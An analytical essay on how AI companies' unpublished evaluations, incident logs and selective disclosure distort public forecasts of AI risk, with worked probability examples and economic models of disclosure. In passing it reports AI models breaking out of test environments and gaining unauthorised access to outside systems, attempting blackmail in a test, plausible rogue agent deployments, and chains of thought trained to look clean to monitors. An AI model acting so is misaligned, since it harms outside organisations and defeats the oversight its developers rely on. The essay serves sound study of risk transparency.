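# Private lab evaluations and the public picture of AI risk

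## What AI companies know, and what it means for a forecast to be distorted

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, build frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They test these models before and after release, use some of them in their own work, and keep records of what goes wrong. This work produces evidence about how likely AI is to cause serious harm. Some of the evidence reaches the public, often months late, and the rest stays inside the company. Officials, academics, journalists and forecasters estimate the same risks from published documents and their own experiments on released models. Their estimates inform laws and arguments over whether to slow AI development, so it matters how much the missing evidence distorts them.

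### Tests, reports and internal use

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or completing a research task. Alignment evaluations measure what it tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users or cheats when that would raise its score.

Developers publish many of the results in a system card (or model card), which describes a model's tests and safeguards and usually appears at release. Anthropic (2026) published one for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a single language model. In June the company corrected the card's summary, which had listed the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the body of the document.

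A risk report has a wider scope. Developers publish these reports periodically to make a case for how much risk their models pose with safeguards in place. Anthropic published the first one under the current version of its safety policy in February 2026. In the August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting against what its developer intends) builds on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. The section ends with an overall rating, expressed in words.

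Such reports often have a full private version and a redacted public one. In a 2026 report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted some passages because they would directly help people misuse models, and others because they would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The company's technical employees could read the redacted passages.

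Internal deployment means that a company uses a model in its own work, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. In August 2026 Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one of the company's tests, models diagnose the root causes of problems that its staff have already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic treats 85% as the score at which a model could fully substitute for its research staff.

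Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer a broader definition. They count any model that a lab uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. This breadth is useful for thinking about risk because outsiders can often see a model but not how the lab uses it.

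### Five kinds of private evidence

AI company staff complained early that their employers did not have to share the evidence they held about risk. On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies "possess substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work, and how large the various risks are. They added that the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

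The signatories added that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower protection did not help much because it covers illegal activity, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent body, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

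The letter contains no example of withheld evidence, and people bound by confidentiality agreements could hardly have given one. It is good testimony that a gap existed, but readers can learn little from it about the gap's size. Some legal duties have appeared since, and the companies' disclosures in 2026 are far more specific about what they hold.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts what AI companies know under three headings (development and deployment, risks and harms, mitigations) to settle which facts should go to governments and which to other developers. For forecasting harm, a more useful division has five parts: tests of unreleased models, alignment results and training practices, the performance of safeguards, incident logs, and data on how much AI speeds up the company's own research.

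Tests of unreleased models give the earliest view of what is coming. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made these deployments highly robust. Someone with access only to released models and public documents could not have done this assessment.

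Alignment results are hard to interpret without knowing how the company trained the model. Of the practices Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, Mowshowitz singled out exposing models' chains of thought to grading pressure. Monitors read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. If training rewards reasoning that looks good to a grader, a model can learn to produce it, which makes a clean transcript weaker evidence of alignment. An outsider who sees only the transcript can't know to trust it less.

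Safeguards can fail without any visible sign. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case from the August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could access. The same setting had turned off both blocking and logging. Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the model. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap itself probably did little harm, but it is evidence about how reliable safeguards are in general, and Anthropic wrote that the discovery led it to consider other, similar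 failures more likely.

Incident logs record what models did. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed some. In August, staff gathering material for METR found a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Members of Congress complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) that Anthropic had not released the relevant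 logs.

Data on research speed matter because AI that accelerates AI research could shorten the time available to deal with every other risk. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is reached when AI has doubled the pace of progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. In August, the company held that its research had become significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and much other non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

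Most of these examples involve Anthropic, largely because it published them. The Next Web observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. A list of known failures therefore depends at least as much on which companies disclose their failures as on which companies have them, and a reader who ranked companies by their number of known failures could easily get the order backwards.

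A company can also hold evidence without knowing what is in it. The January incident was in Anthropic's files for about seven months before anyone noticed it. Even the people who read the evidence disagree about it. The decision to raise the misalignment rating in August "was genuinely contested inside the company", according to Anthropic's own model, which the company commissioned to review the report. Access can be partial, too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal report alone in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, so they had more access than an ordinary reader but less than an employee.

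Most scientists outside the companies are in a worse position. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, blames a "massive information asymmetry" for their difficulty in joining debates about safety standards. She also argues that companies' public claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.

### Bias, lost resolution and delay

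Hidden evidence can distort a public forecast in three ways, and they need different remedies.

Bias means the forecast is wrong on average. If the public gives each of a thousand models a 2% risk of causing harm and 48 of them do, the public is biased towards optimism. Lost resolution means the forecast is right on average but wrong for individual models, because the public gives dangerous and safe models the same number. Delay means the public reaches the right number, but later than insiders.

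We can use probability theory to distinguish bias from lost resolution. Let *q* be the probability that a careful reasoner would give some harmful event after seeing all the company's information and all public information. Let *p* be the probability that the same reasoner would give it from the public information alone. *q* is an idealisation of what the evidence supports, which may differ from what the company announces or any one employee believes.

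The outsider does not know *q* but can think about what it might be. Given what is public, the private evidence could be in various states, some likelier than others, and each state would lead the insider to a particular number. The outsider's own probability has to equal the average of those numbers, weighted by how likely each one is:

*p* = E[*q* | public information]

If *p* were higher than this average, the outsider would expect a look at the files to bring the estimate down, and ought to bring it down now. The gap between insider and outsider is therefore zero on average. Its typical size is another matter. Since *p* is the mean of *q*, the expected squared gap is by definition the variance of *q*:

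E[(*q* − *p*)² | public information] = Var(*q* | public information)

The variance depends on how much the private evidence could change a careful reader's estimate, and has little to do with how much of it a company holds. A single test result could change every reader's estimate even if millions of transcripts would not.

All this assumes that insider and outsider start from the same background assumptions, and that the outsider reasons well about why some things are public and others are not. The second assumption is more likely to fail, because companies may publish good results and stay silent about bad ones, and readers may not allow for this. Their forecast, *f*, then differs from *p*, and the expected squared gap grows to Var(*q* | public information) + (*p* − *f*)². Better reasoning can remove the added term, which is the squared bias, but only more disclosure can reduce the variance.

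Suppose a company runs one decisive internal test on each new model. The result is good 90% of the time, and insiders then put the risk of serious harm at 2%. The other 10% of the time the result is bad, and they put the risk at 30%. These figures are invented. A public that knows how often each result occurs, but never sees a result, should put the risk at 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

| Test result | How often | Insiders' probability | Public's probability | Public's error |
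|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 2% | 4.8% | 2.8 points too high |
| Bad | 10% | 30% | 4.8% | 25.2 points too low |

Out of a thousand such models, 48 would cause serious harm, as the public expects. The public forecast is calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 4.8% happen 4.8% of the time. But it is wrong for every model. It is 2.8 percentage points too high for 900 of them and 25.2 points too low for the other 100, which account for 30 of the 48 harms. The root-mean-square gap, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, is the square root of 0.9 × 2.8² + 0.1 × 25.2², or 8.4 percentage points. A regulator who steps in whenever the risk exceeds 10% would step in 100 times if they used the insiders' forecasts, but never if they used the public one.

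Inside access does not let companies reliably predict which models will do serious harm, either. In the same example, 18 of the harms come from models with good test results, and 70 of the 100 models with bad results do no serious harm.

Now suppose the public wrongly assumes that every unseen result was good, and so forecasts 2% each time. It expects 20 harms but 48 occur, which is a serious bias. Yet the root-mean-square gap between its forecasts and the insiders' rises only from 8.4 percentage points to about 8.9. With these numbers, nearly all of the gap comes from not seeing the results rather than from assuming they were good. Other numbers would divide the gap differently, and how far ahead insiders really are is an empirical question.

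Suppose the company in the example runs its test in January and publishes the result in July. The public's forecast then stays at 4.8% for half a year before moving to 2% or 30%. Real lags have been about this long. Anthropic's classifier gap ended in April 2026 and became public in August, and the January incident became public in September. In early November, METR published its judgement about the models of mid-July, but the companies had moved on from those models by then. Mowshowitz thought even the one-month lag built into the August risk report had come to seem long. The harm a lag does depends on which decisions are made during it. In the example, a regulator who had to rule on the model in March would face the full 8.4-point gap, while one who could wait until September would face none.

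## What AI companies publish and what they leave out

Most published test results appear in system cards. Companies decide how long these documents are, when to publish them and, within limits the law has begun to set, which models get one. Their practices differ so much that an outsider can learn a great deal about Anthropic's Claude models and very little about most Chinese ones.

### System cards

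In 2025 Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI each released an important model without a system card. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March and published a six-page card about three weeks later, explaining the delay by calling the first version experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and never published a card for it, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. Google's and OpenAI's explanations relied on their own definitions of a release and a frontier model, which let the companies decide when their promises to publish apply.

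These gaps have mostly closed. Later in 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI published cards for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 on launch day, and by mid-2026 critics were complaining more about the contents of the companies' documents than about missing documents. One detailed set of complaints comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3.

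The index credited Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research on their own and whether they scheme against their developers. OpenAI got the best marks for risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and used a wider range of outside testers. But the Future of Life Institute urged it to assess the risks of internal deployment before a model is widely used inside the company. Google DeepMind had extended its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment. Meta had begun to describe in more detail how it identifies risks. xAI had published no data on how well its models do AI research, and no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions.

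The cards also differ in length. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, has about 120 pages, and the one for Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has more than 200. OpenAI's GPT-5 card has about 60. Google divides its material between a short model card and a separate report on severe risks. Grok 4's card has fewer than ten pages. Meta's card for Llama 4, from April 2025, gives the company's conclusions about weapons and cyberattacks without the scores behind them. Page counts are a crude measure of how informative a card is, since a forecaster can learn more from one decisive result than from a hundred pages of routine ones, but a ten-page card has little room for the details of a test.

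The longer documents contain plenty that is bad for business. In the May 2025 card, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer in a contrived test. Anthropic also disclosed the lapse in its bioweapon filters, and OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Readers still can't tell how much bad news the companies keep back. They also can't tell whether the published results support the conclusions drawn from them.

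### Chinese developers

The most systematic count of published safety results covers China. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun) released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 releases. For nine of these, or 1.1% of all 857, the result was available at or before launch. The other 22 results came out after launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result for the particular model.

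The 3.6% figure probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because it gives every release the same weight. Nine companies could hardly have produced 857 flagship models in under six years. Many of the releases must be small models or variants, for which few developers would publish a separate safety test. The review also has no American comparison group. But neither point does much to explain the 1.1% figure. If the companies had routinely published results for their flagships at launch, far more than nine releases would have them.

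SemiAnalysis noted that the companies could have run tests privately. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, has tested Chinese models without publishing all the details. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its mildest category. CAICT anonymises most of the results it reports, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Readers can use anonymous results to estimate how common dangerous models are, but not to identify them.

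In other cases there may have been nothing to publish. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in late 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have done any safety testing beforehand. Outsiders cannot tell from the public record whether a model was never tested or was tested and the results kept secret.

Many Chinese developers release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so outsiders can run tests missing from the developers' reports. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai had reported no results on agent security, meaning whether an attacker can take over a model that acts on a user's behalf. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, and measured how often the model carried them out. For each scenario, it used whichever of 31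 public attacks had worked best in earlier trials.

The French developer Mistral defends its record on similar grounds. It told Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, that the Future of Life Institute's approach penalises open models, and that independent scrutiny of such models is a check on companies that decide behind closed doors what is safe. This is a good argument for capabilities and some safeguards, but outside scrutiny does not show how the developer trained the model, what happened when its own staff used it, or what its next model can do. Outside tests also start only after release, and nobody can recall downloaded weights if the results are bad.

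Chinese practice may have begun to change since SemiAnalysis's count ended. According to Ma (2026), DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk around the start of December 2026 that sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax reported that its new M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's infrastructure. The company strengthened its defences in response, and it also withheld some of M4's capabilities from the public version. Ma's article, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, appeared in the state-run Global Times and relays the companies' own accounts, but a company interested only in its image would probably have left out the MiniMax finding.

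### Grades and scores

Several organisations grade AI companies on openness. Their results are useful for comparing developers, as long as the reader knows what each one measures. Two of the six categories in the Future of Life Institute's index bear most directly on private evidence:

| Developer | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Yes |
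| OpenAI | B− | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | No |
| xAI | D | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | D− | F | No |

The grade for information sharing is a loose measure of disclosure, since a company could publish all its test results and still lose marks for its lobbying. Some of the grade's ten indicators fit well, such as whether a company reports serious incidents and whether it publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models. Others cover whether the company answered the survey, how it has tried to shape AI laws, and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

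The Future of Life Institute's risk assessment grade is more relevant. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how openly the company describes its elicitation (its efforts to get a model to show its full ability), experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm, and the role of outside testers. But the experts worked mainly from public documents, so a company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing may get the same F as one that doesn't test. The institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also had to assume that the companies' official reports were truthful.

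As Axios pointed out, the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its graders share its worries. A less worried panel might well have given higher grades, but it would probably have put the same three companies at the top, because they publish much more about their tests than the rest.

That ranking depends on the questions being about tests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), produced with researchers at MIT and Princeton, mostly covers other topics. It scores companies on 100 indicators of how they build their models, what the models are like and what happens once people use them. In the newest edition, from December 2025, 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100. They did especially badly on disclosing where their training data came from and what it contains. Google, OpenAI, xAI, Amazon, Midjourney and Mistral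 got no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Forecasters want these facts because they help show how much of a model's improvement came from scale and how much from better methods.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* puts companies' average transparency score at 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. The average fell partly because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy, but companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to prepare a transparency report, compared with only 30% in 2025. The researchers had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic.

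IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and stay in business, although IBM isn't competing to build the most capable models, so it has less to lose by disclosing. The five index companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, finished in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the accompanying paper, suggests that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. The five developers with open weights scored higher on average than the eight without, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, finished in the bottom half.

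The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* is the best survey of what companies publish about harm that has already happened. The nonprofit reviewed more than 150 documents from 13 organisations to see how well they report what their models do after release. The leading organisations had made significant progress in sharing data on how people use AI, and moderate progress in reporting incidents and policy violations. The rest of the field had made only limited progress in reporting incidents. The public now has more information than ever about AI use and its possible effects on jobs, but the Partnership on AI concluded that the prevalence of harms and serious incidents remains unknown. For example, developers report the child sexual abuse material they find, but outsiders can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are.

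Forecasters need to know how often incidents occur, and they can't work that out from a list of incidents unless the company also says how much it searched. Anthropic reported this for its cybersecurity incidents, but the rate is still rough because its searches could have missed cases, as the first one did. For most published incidents, companies don't say how much they searched.

Readers who see a bad result may still be unable to tell what the company will do about it. Companies write safety frameworks to describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best practices of all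 12 would have scored 54%. Every framework scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company would tolerate, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' promises, so a company may behave better or worse than its score would lead readers to expect. The Future of Life Institute used their organisation's indicators in its own grades for safety frameworks, which makes low marks from both weaker evidence than low marks from two fully independent assessments.

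### Research that stays inside

Companies also do safety research that never appears in a system card, and they don't publish all of it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to convince several colleagues before they could publish. Former staff told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay by a participant in the research training programme MATS, cites this report along with accounts from current and former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

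A six-month embargo on every strategic paper delays what the public learns, whatever the papers' findings. If managers also block papers for making Gemini look bad, the published papers give too favourable an impression and mislead readers who don't allow for this. The Financial Times' sources described both practices, but nobody outside the company knows how many papers either one affected.

Two accounts of how much safety work OpenAI publishes seem to conflict. Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, wrote in July 2025 that most of it was unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, wrote that most of its research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster) was published. Both could be right. French-Owen was describing a large group that mostly worked on practical problems such as hate speech, self-harm and bioweapons, and that built systems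 more often than it wrote papers. Gao meant a smaller, more theoretical field.

The accounts of pressure are harder to reconcile. Steven Adler, another former employee, said he met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that over the years it had become harder to get approval, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. Gao reported no such pressure on himself but added that he might be unusually good at ignoring it. A former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, since disbanded, recalled being mostly free to publish. These few people worked on different teams in different years, and their accounts could all be accurate.

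Two unnamed Anthropic researchers gave the essay's author similar answers about a year and a half apart. The first said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but that it did not publish everything. The second said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things" and that teams weighed the value of a paper against the work of writing it. Both accounts come from the company's own staff, but Anthropic's publications are at least consistent with them.

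AI companies have good reasons to leave some research unpublished. Writing a paper takes weeks that a small team could spend on the next problem. Much safety work is engineering, with small improvements that no journal would publish. Some results are dual-use, meaning that they could help people do harm or help competitors build more capable models. A company has an obvious reason to withhold a working method for bypassing a released model's safeguards, for example. It may also hold back an alarming early finding until it has checked the result. *On closed-door AI safety research* concludes that reasons like these probably explain most unpublished safety work.

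But the same essay describes incentives not to publish. A company may not want to publicise a safety method that it considers too expensive to use, or share one that makes its products more reliable than its competitors'. In a 2025 study, employees of self-driving car companies said they regarded safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. There is no direct evidence that AI companies withhold important safety methods for this reason. The innocent explanations also make withholding hard to detect, because an outsider can't distinguish a paper that nobody had time to write from one that a manager stopped.

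AI companies share some unpublished information with each other. In March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed a Frontier Model Forum agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying advances in capability. Arrangements like this may reduce the risk, but they don't help the public estimate it. The Partnership on AI warns that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly direct information into private channels.

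The papers that companies publish lean towards tests done before release. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 383 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the rest came from six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing. Only 4% of their papers dealt with high-stakes topics in everyday use, such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

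The figure for the universities was only 6%, so secrecy can't be the whole explanation. Academics have different incentives, but they also lack the data. Strauss and colleagues note that only the companies can see how their models respond to millions of real users and where they fail. The count leaves out system cards, so it understates how much the companies disclose overall.

### The five kinds of evidence by developer

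Companies disclose most of their private evidence only in part. In the table below, "published" would mean that outsiders could check a company's conclusions from public documents alone, but no developer meets that standard for any of the five kinds of evidence. "In part" ranges from a few scores in a short model card to the hundreds of pages that Anthropic publishes. "Not published" means the company must have the evidence, because anyone who trains a model measures it along the way, but has released nothing substantial. "Unknown" means outsiders can't tell whether the company has gathered the evidence.

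What the public knows about three of the companies' unreleased models comes largely from METR's tests in February and March 2026. OpenAI's entry for research speed is based on the pretraining loss curves it published in November, which show how quickly its base models are improving but not how much of the improvement is due to AI. The last column combines several companies, most of which have published less than the column suggests.

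| Kind of evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Leading Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | In part | In part, mainly through METR | In part, mainly through METR | In part, mainly through METR | Not published | Not published |
| Alignment results and training practices | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part (mainly Alibaba) |
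| Performance of safeguards | In part, including a major failure | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part, for a few models |
| Incident logs | In part: summaries and search sizes | In part: the Hugging Face case | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | In part (MiniMax) |
| Effect of AI on research speed | In part: a judgement and some data | In part: loss curves only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

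## What a company's silence tells the public

If a company would have published a good evaluation result, its silence is evidence that the result was bad. Economists worked out this logic around 1980 for sellers who know more than their customers about what they sell. In its purest form, it implies that companies can't hide anything by staying silent.

### Unravelling

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box may hold anywhere from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may not lie, but may leave the box unlabelled or write something vague, such as "at least six apples". Buyers who think this through will take that label to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have earned more by writing "at least seven". They will assume that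 a box with no label is empty. The seller foresees this and labels every box with the true number.

When there are many companies, the pressure to publish spreads in steps, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose each company has measured its model's safety on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), every score is equally likely, and every company wants the public to think its model is safe. If nobody published, the public would assume an average score of 0.5 for each model, so companies above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once they do, the silent companies average only 0.25, so those between 0.25 and 0.5 gain by publishing too. The average for the rest falls to 0.125, and so on, until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

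Unravelling doesn't depend on competition. It happens even in Grossman's model, where the seller is a monopolist who will never deal with the buyer again, which should be the easiest case for misleading people. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal product data but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any withheld data are very unfavourable, so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

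These results hold only under strict conditions. The audience must know that the company holds evidence, be able to check what it discloses, and know whether it would rather score high or low. The audience must also be sceptical enough to follow the argument to its end, and disclosure must cost nothing. Milgrom acknowledged that the buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few members of the public could do with an AI company.

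Grossman also considered products whose quality buyers can't check. Because anyone can observe a breakdown, a seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns, and buyers will suspect a seller who offers less than full cover. This works for cars, but an AI company can't credibly promise to pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so a warranty is a poor substitute for evidence about the worst risks.

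### When the public doesn't know whether evidence exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In Dye's model, they can stay silent because some managers have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, presents the version of the model that economists now use, which also draws on a 1988 paper by Jung and Kwon. Managers with bad news stay silent, and the public can't tell them from managers with no news. The public therefore lowers its estimate of every silent company, but not to the worst possible value.

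With safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, the result has a simple formula. Let *h* be the probability that a company holds evidence, and *t* the lowest score that a company would publish. Companies without evidence make up 1 − *h* of the total, and their average safety is ½. Companies that hold evidence and hide it make up *ht* of the total, and their average safety is *t*/2. The average safety of a silent company is therefore

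[(1 − *h*) × ½ + *ht* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *h*) + *ht*]

A company with a score of exactly *t* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so this average must equal *t*. Multiplying out gives *ht*² + 2(1 − *h*)*t* − (1 − *h*) = 0, and the positive solution is

*t* = √(1 − *h*) / (1 + √(1 − *h*))

If three in four companies hold evidence, *t* is 1/3. Half of all companies are then silent, and half of those are hiding a score below 1/3.

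| Chance that a company holds evidence | Lowest score published | Share of companies silent | Share of silent companies hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When a few companies truly lack evidence, many more can hide bad results by staying silent. If only 1% of companies lack evidence, 10% stay silent, because the worst-scoring companies can still claim to be among the 1%.

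Bad news from another source can push a silent company to disclose. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, pointed out that managers sometimes disclose only after investors have learned bad news, to show that things are less bad than feared. This reveals that the managers had been withholding information. Suppose that *h* is 75% and outsiders discover that a silent company's model scores below 0.5. The lowest score worth publishing then drops from 1/3 to 1/6, so a company with a score of 0.25 would now publish a result it would previously have withheld.

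A late disclosure doesn't always mean the company was hiding something. Anthropic found its cybersecurity incidents only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. In Dye's model, a company that hasn't looked through its transcripts counts as having no evidence.

### Silence in the earlier example

In the earlier example, 90% of models get a good test result and have a 2% risk of serious harm, while the other 10% get a bad result and have a 30% risk. If nobody knows anything about a model, its risk is 4.8%. If the company publishes every good result, withholds every bad one, and doesn't always run the test, a reader who sees no result has to average the risk over models that the company never tested and models that did badly.

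Suppose a company runs a test on 900 of its 1,000 models and publishes only the 810 good results. It is silent about the other 190 models, of which 90 had bad results and 100 weren't tested. The models with bad results account for 27 expected harms and the untested models for 4.8, so the average risk for a model the company is silent about is 31.8 out of 190, or about 17%.

| Chance that the company ran the test | Share of models with no published result | Correct risk after silence | Naive reader's risk after silence |
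|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 7% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 19% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 11% | 28% | 4.8% |

A naive reader treats silence as uninformative and so stays at 4.8% in every row. The resulting error grows from small when testing is patchy to very large when it is nearly universal. A regulator who steps in at 10% should do so on silence alone once the chance that the company ran the test exceeds about 72%.

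The reason for innocent silence doesn't affect these numbers. Suppose the company tests every model but doesn't publish a random tenth of its good results, because it is rushed or wants to protect trade secrets. If it also withholds every bad result, it is again silent about 19% of its models, and the risk after silence is again 17%.

That is convenient, because outsiders rarely know how often a company tests but can count how often it says nothing. Let *S* be the share of models with no published result, and assume that this share includes every model that did badly on the test or would have done badly. Those models are 10% of the total and have a risk of 30%, while the other silent ones have a risk of 2%. The risk after silence is then

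2% + 2.8% / *S*

The figures of 2% and 2.8% come from the invented example, but in general a reader should worry more about a company's silence the less often that company is silent.

### When disclosure is costly

A company known to have evidence may also keep quiet because publishing it is expensive. Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the basic model in 1983. This can be the cost of producing and checking the information, or the loss from letting competitors see it.

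On the same scale from 0 to 1, suppose publishing has a cost *c* in the same units. A company with a score at the threshold *T* gets *T* − *c* if it publishes. If it stays silent, the public assumes it has the average score of the silent companies, *T*/2. These are equal when *T* = 2*c*, so companies scoring below 2*c* stay silent. A cost of 0.1 keeps the bottom fifth of companies silent. A cost of 0.3 keeps every company scoring below 0.6 silent, including some that are safer than average, and at a cost of 0.5 no company publishes.

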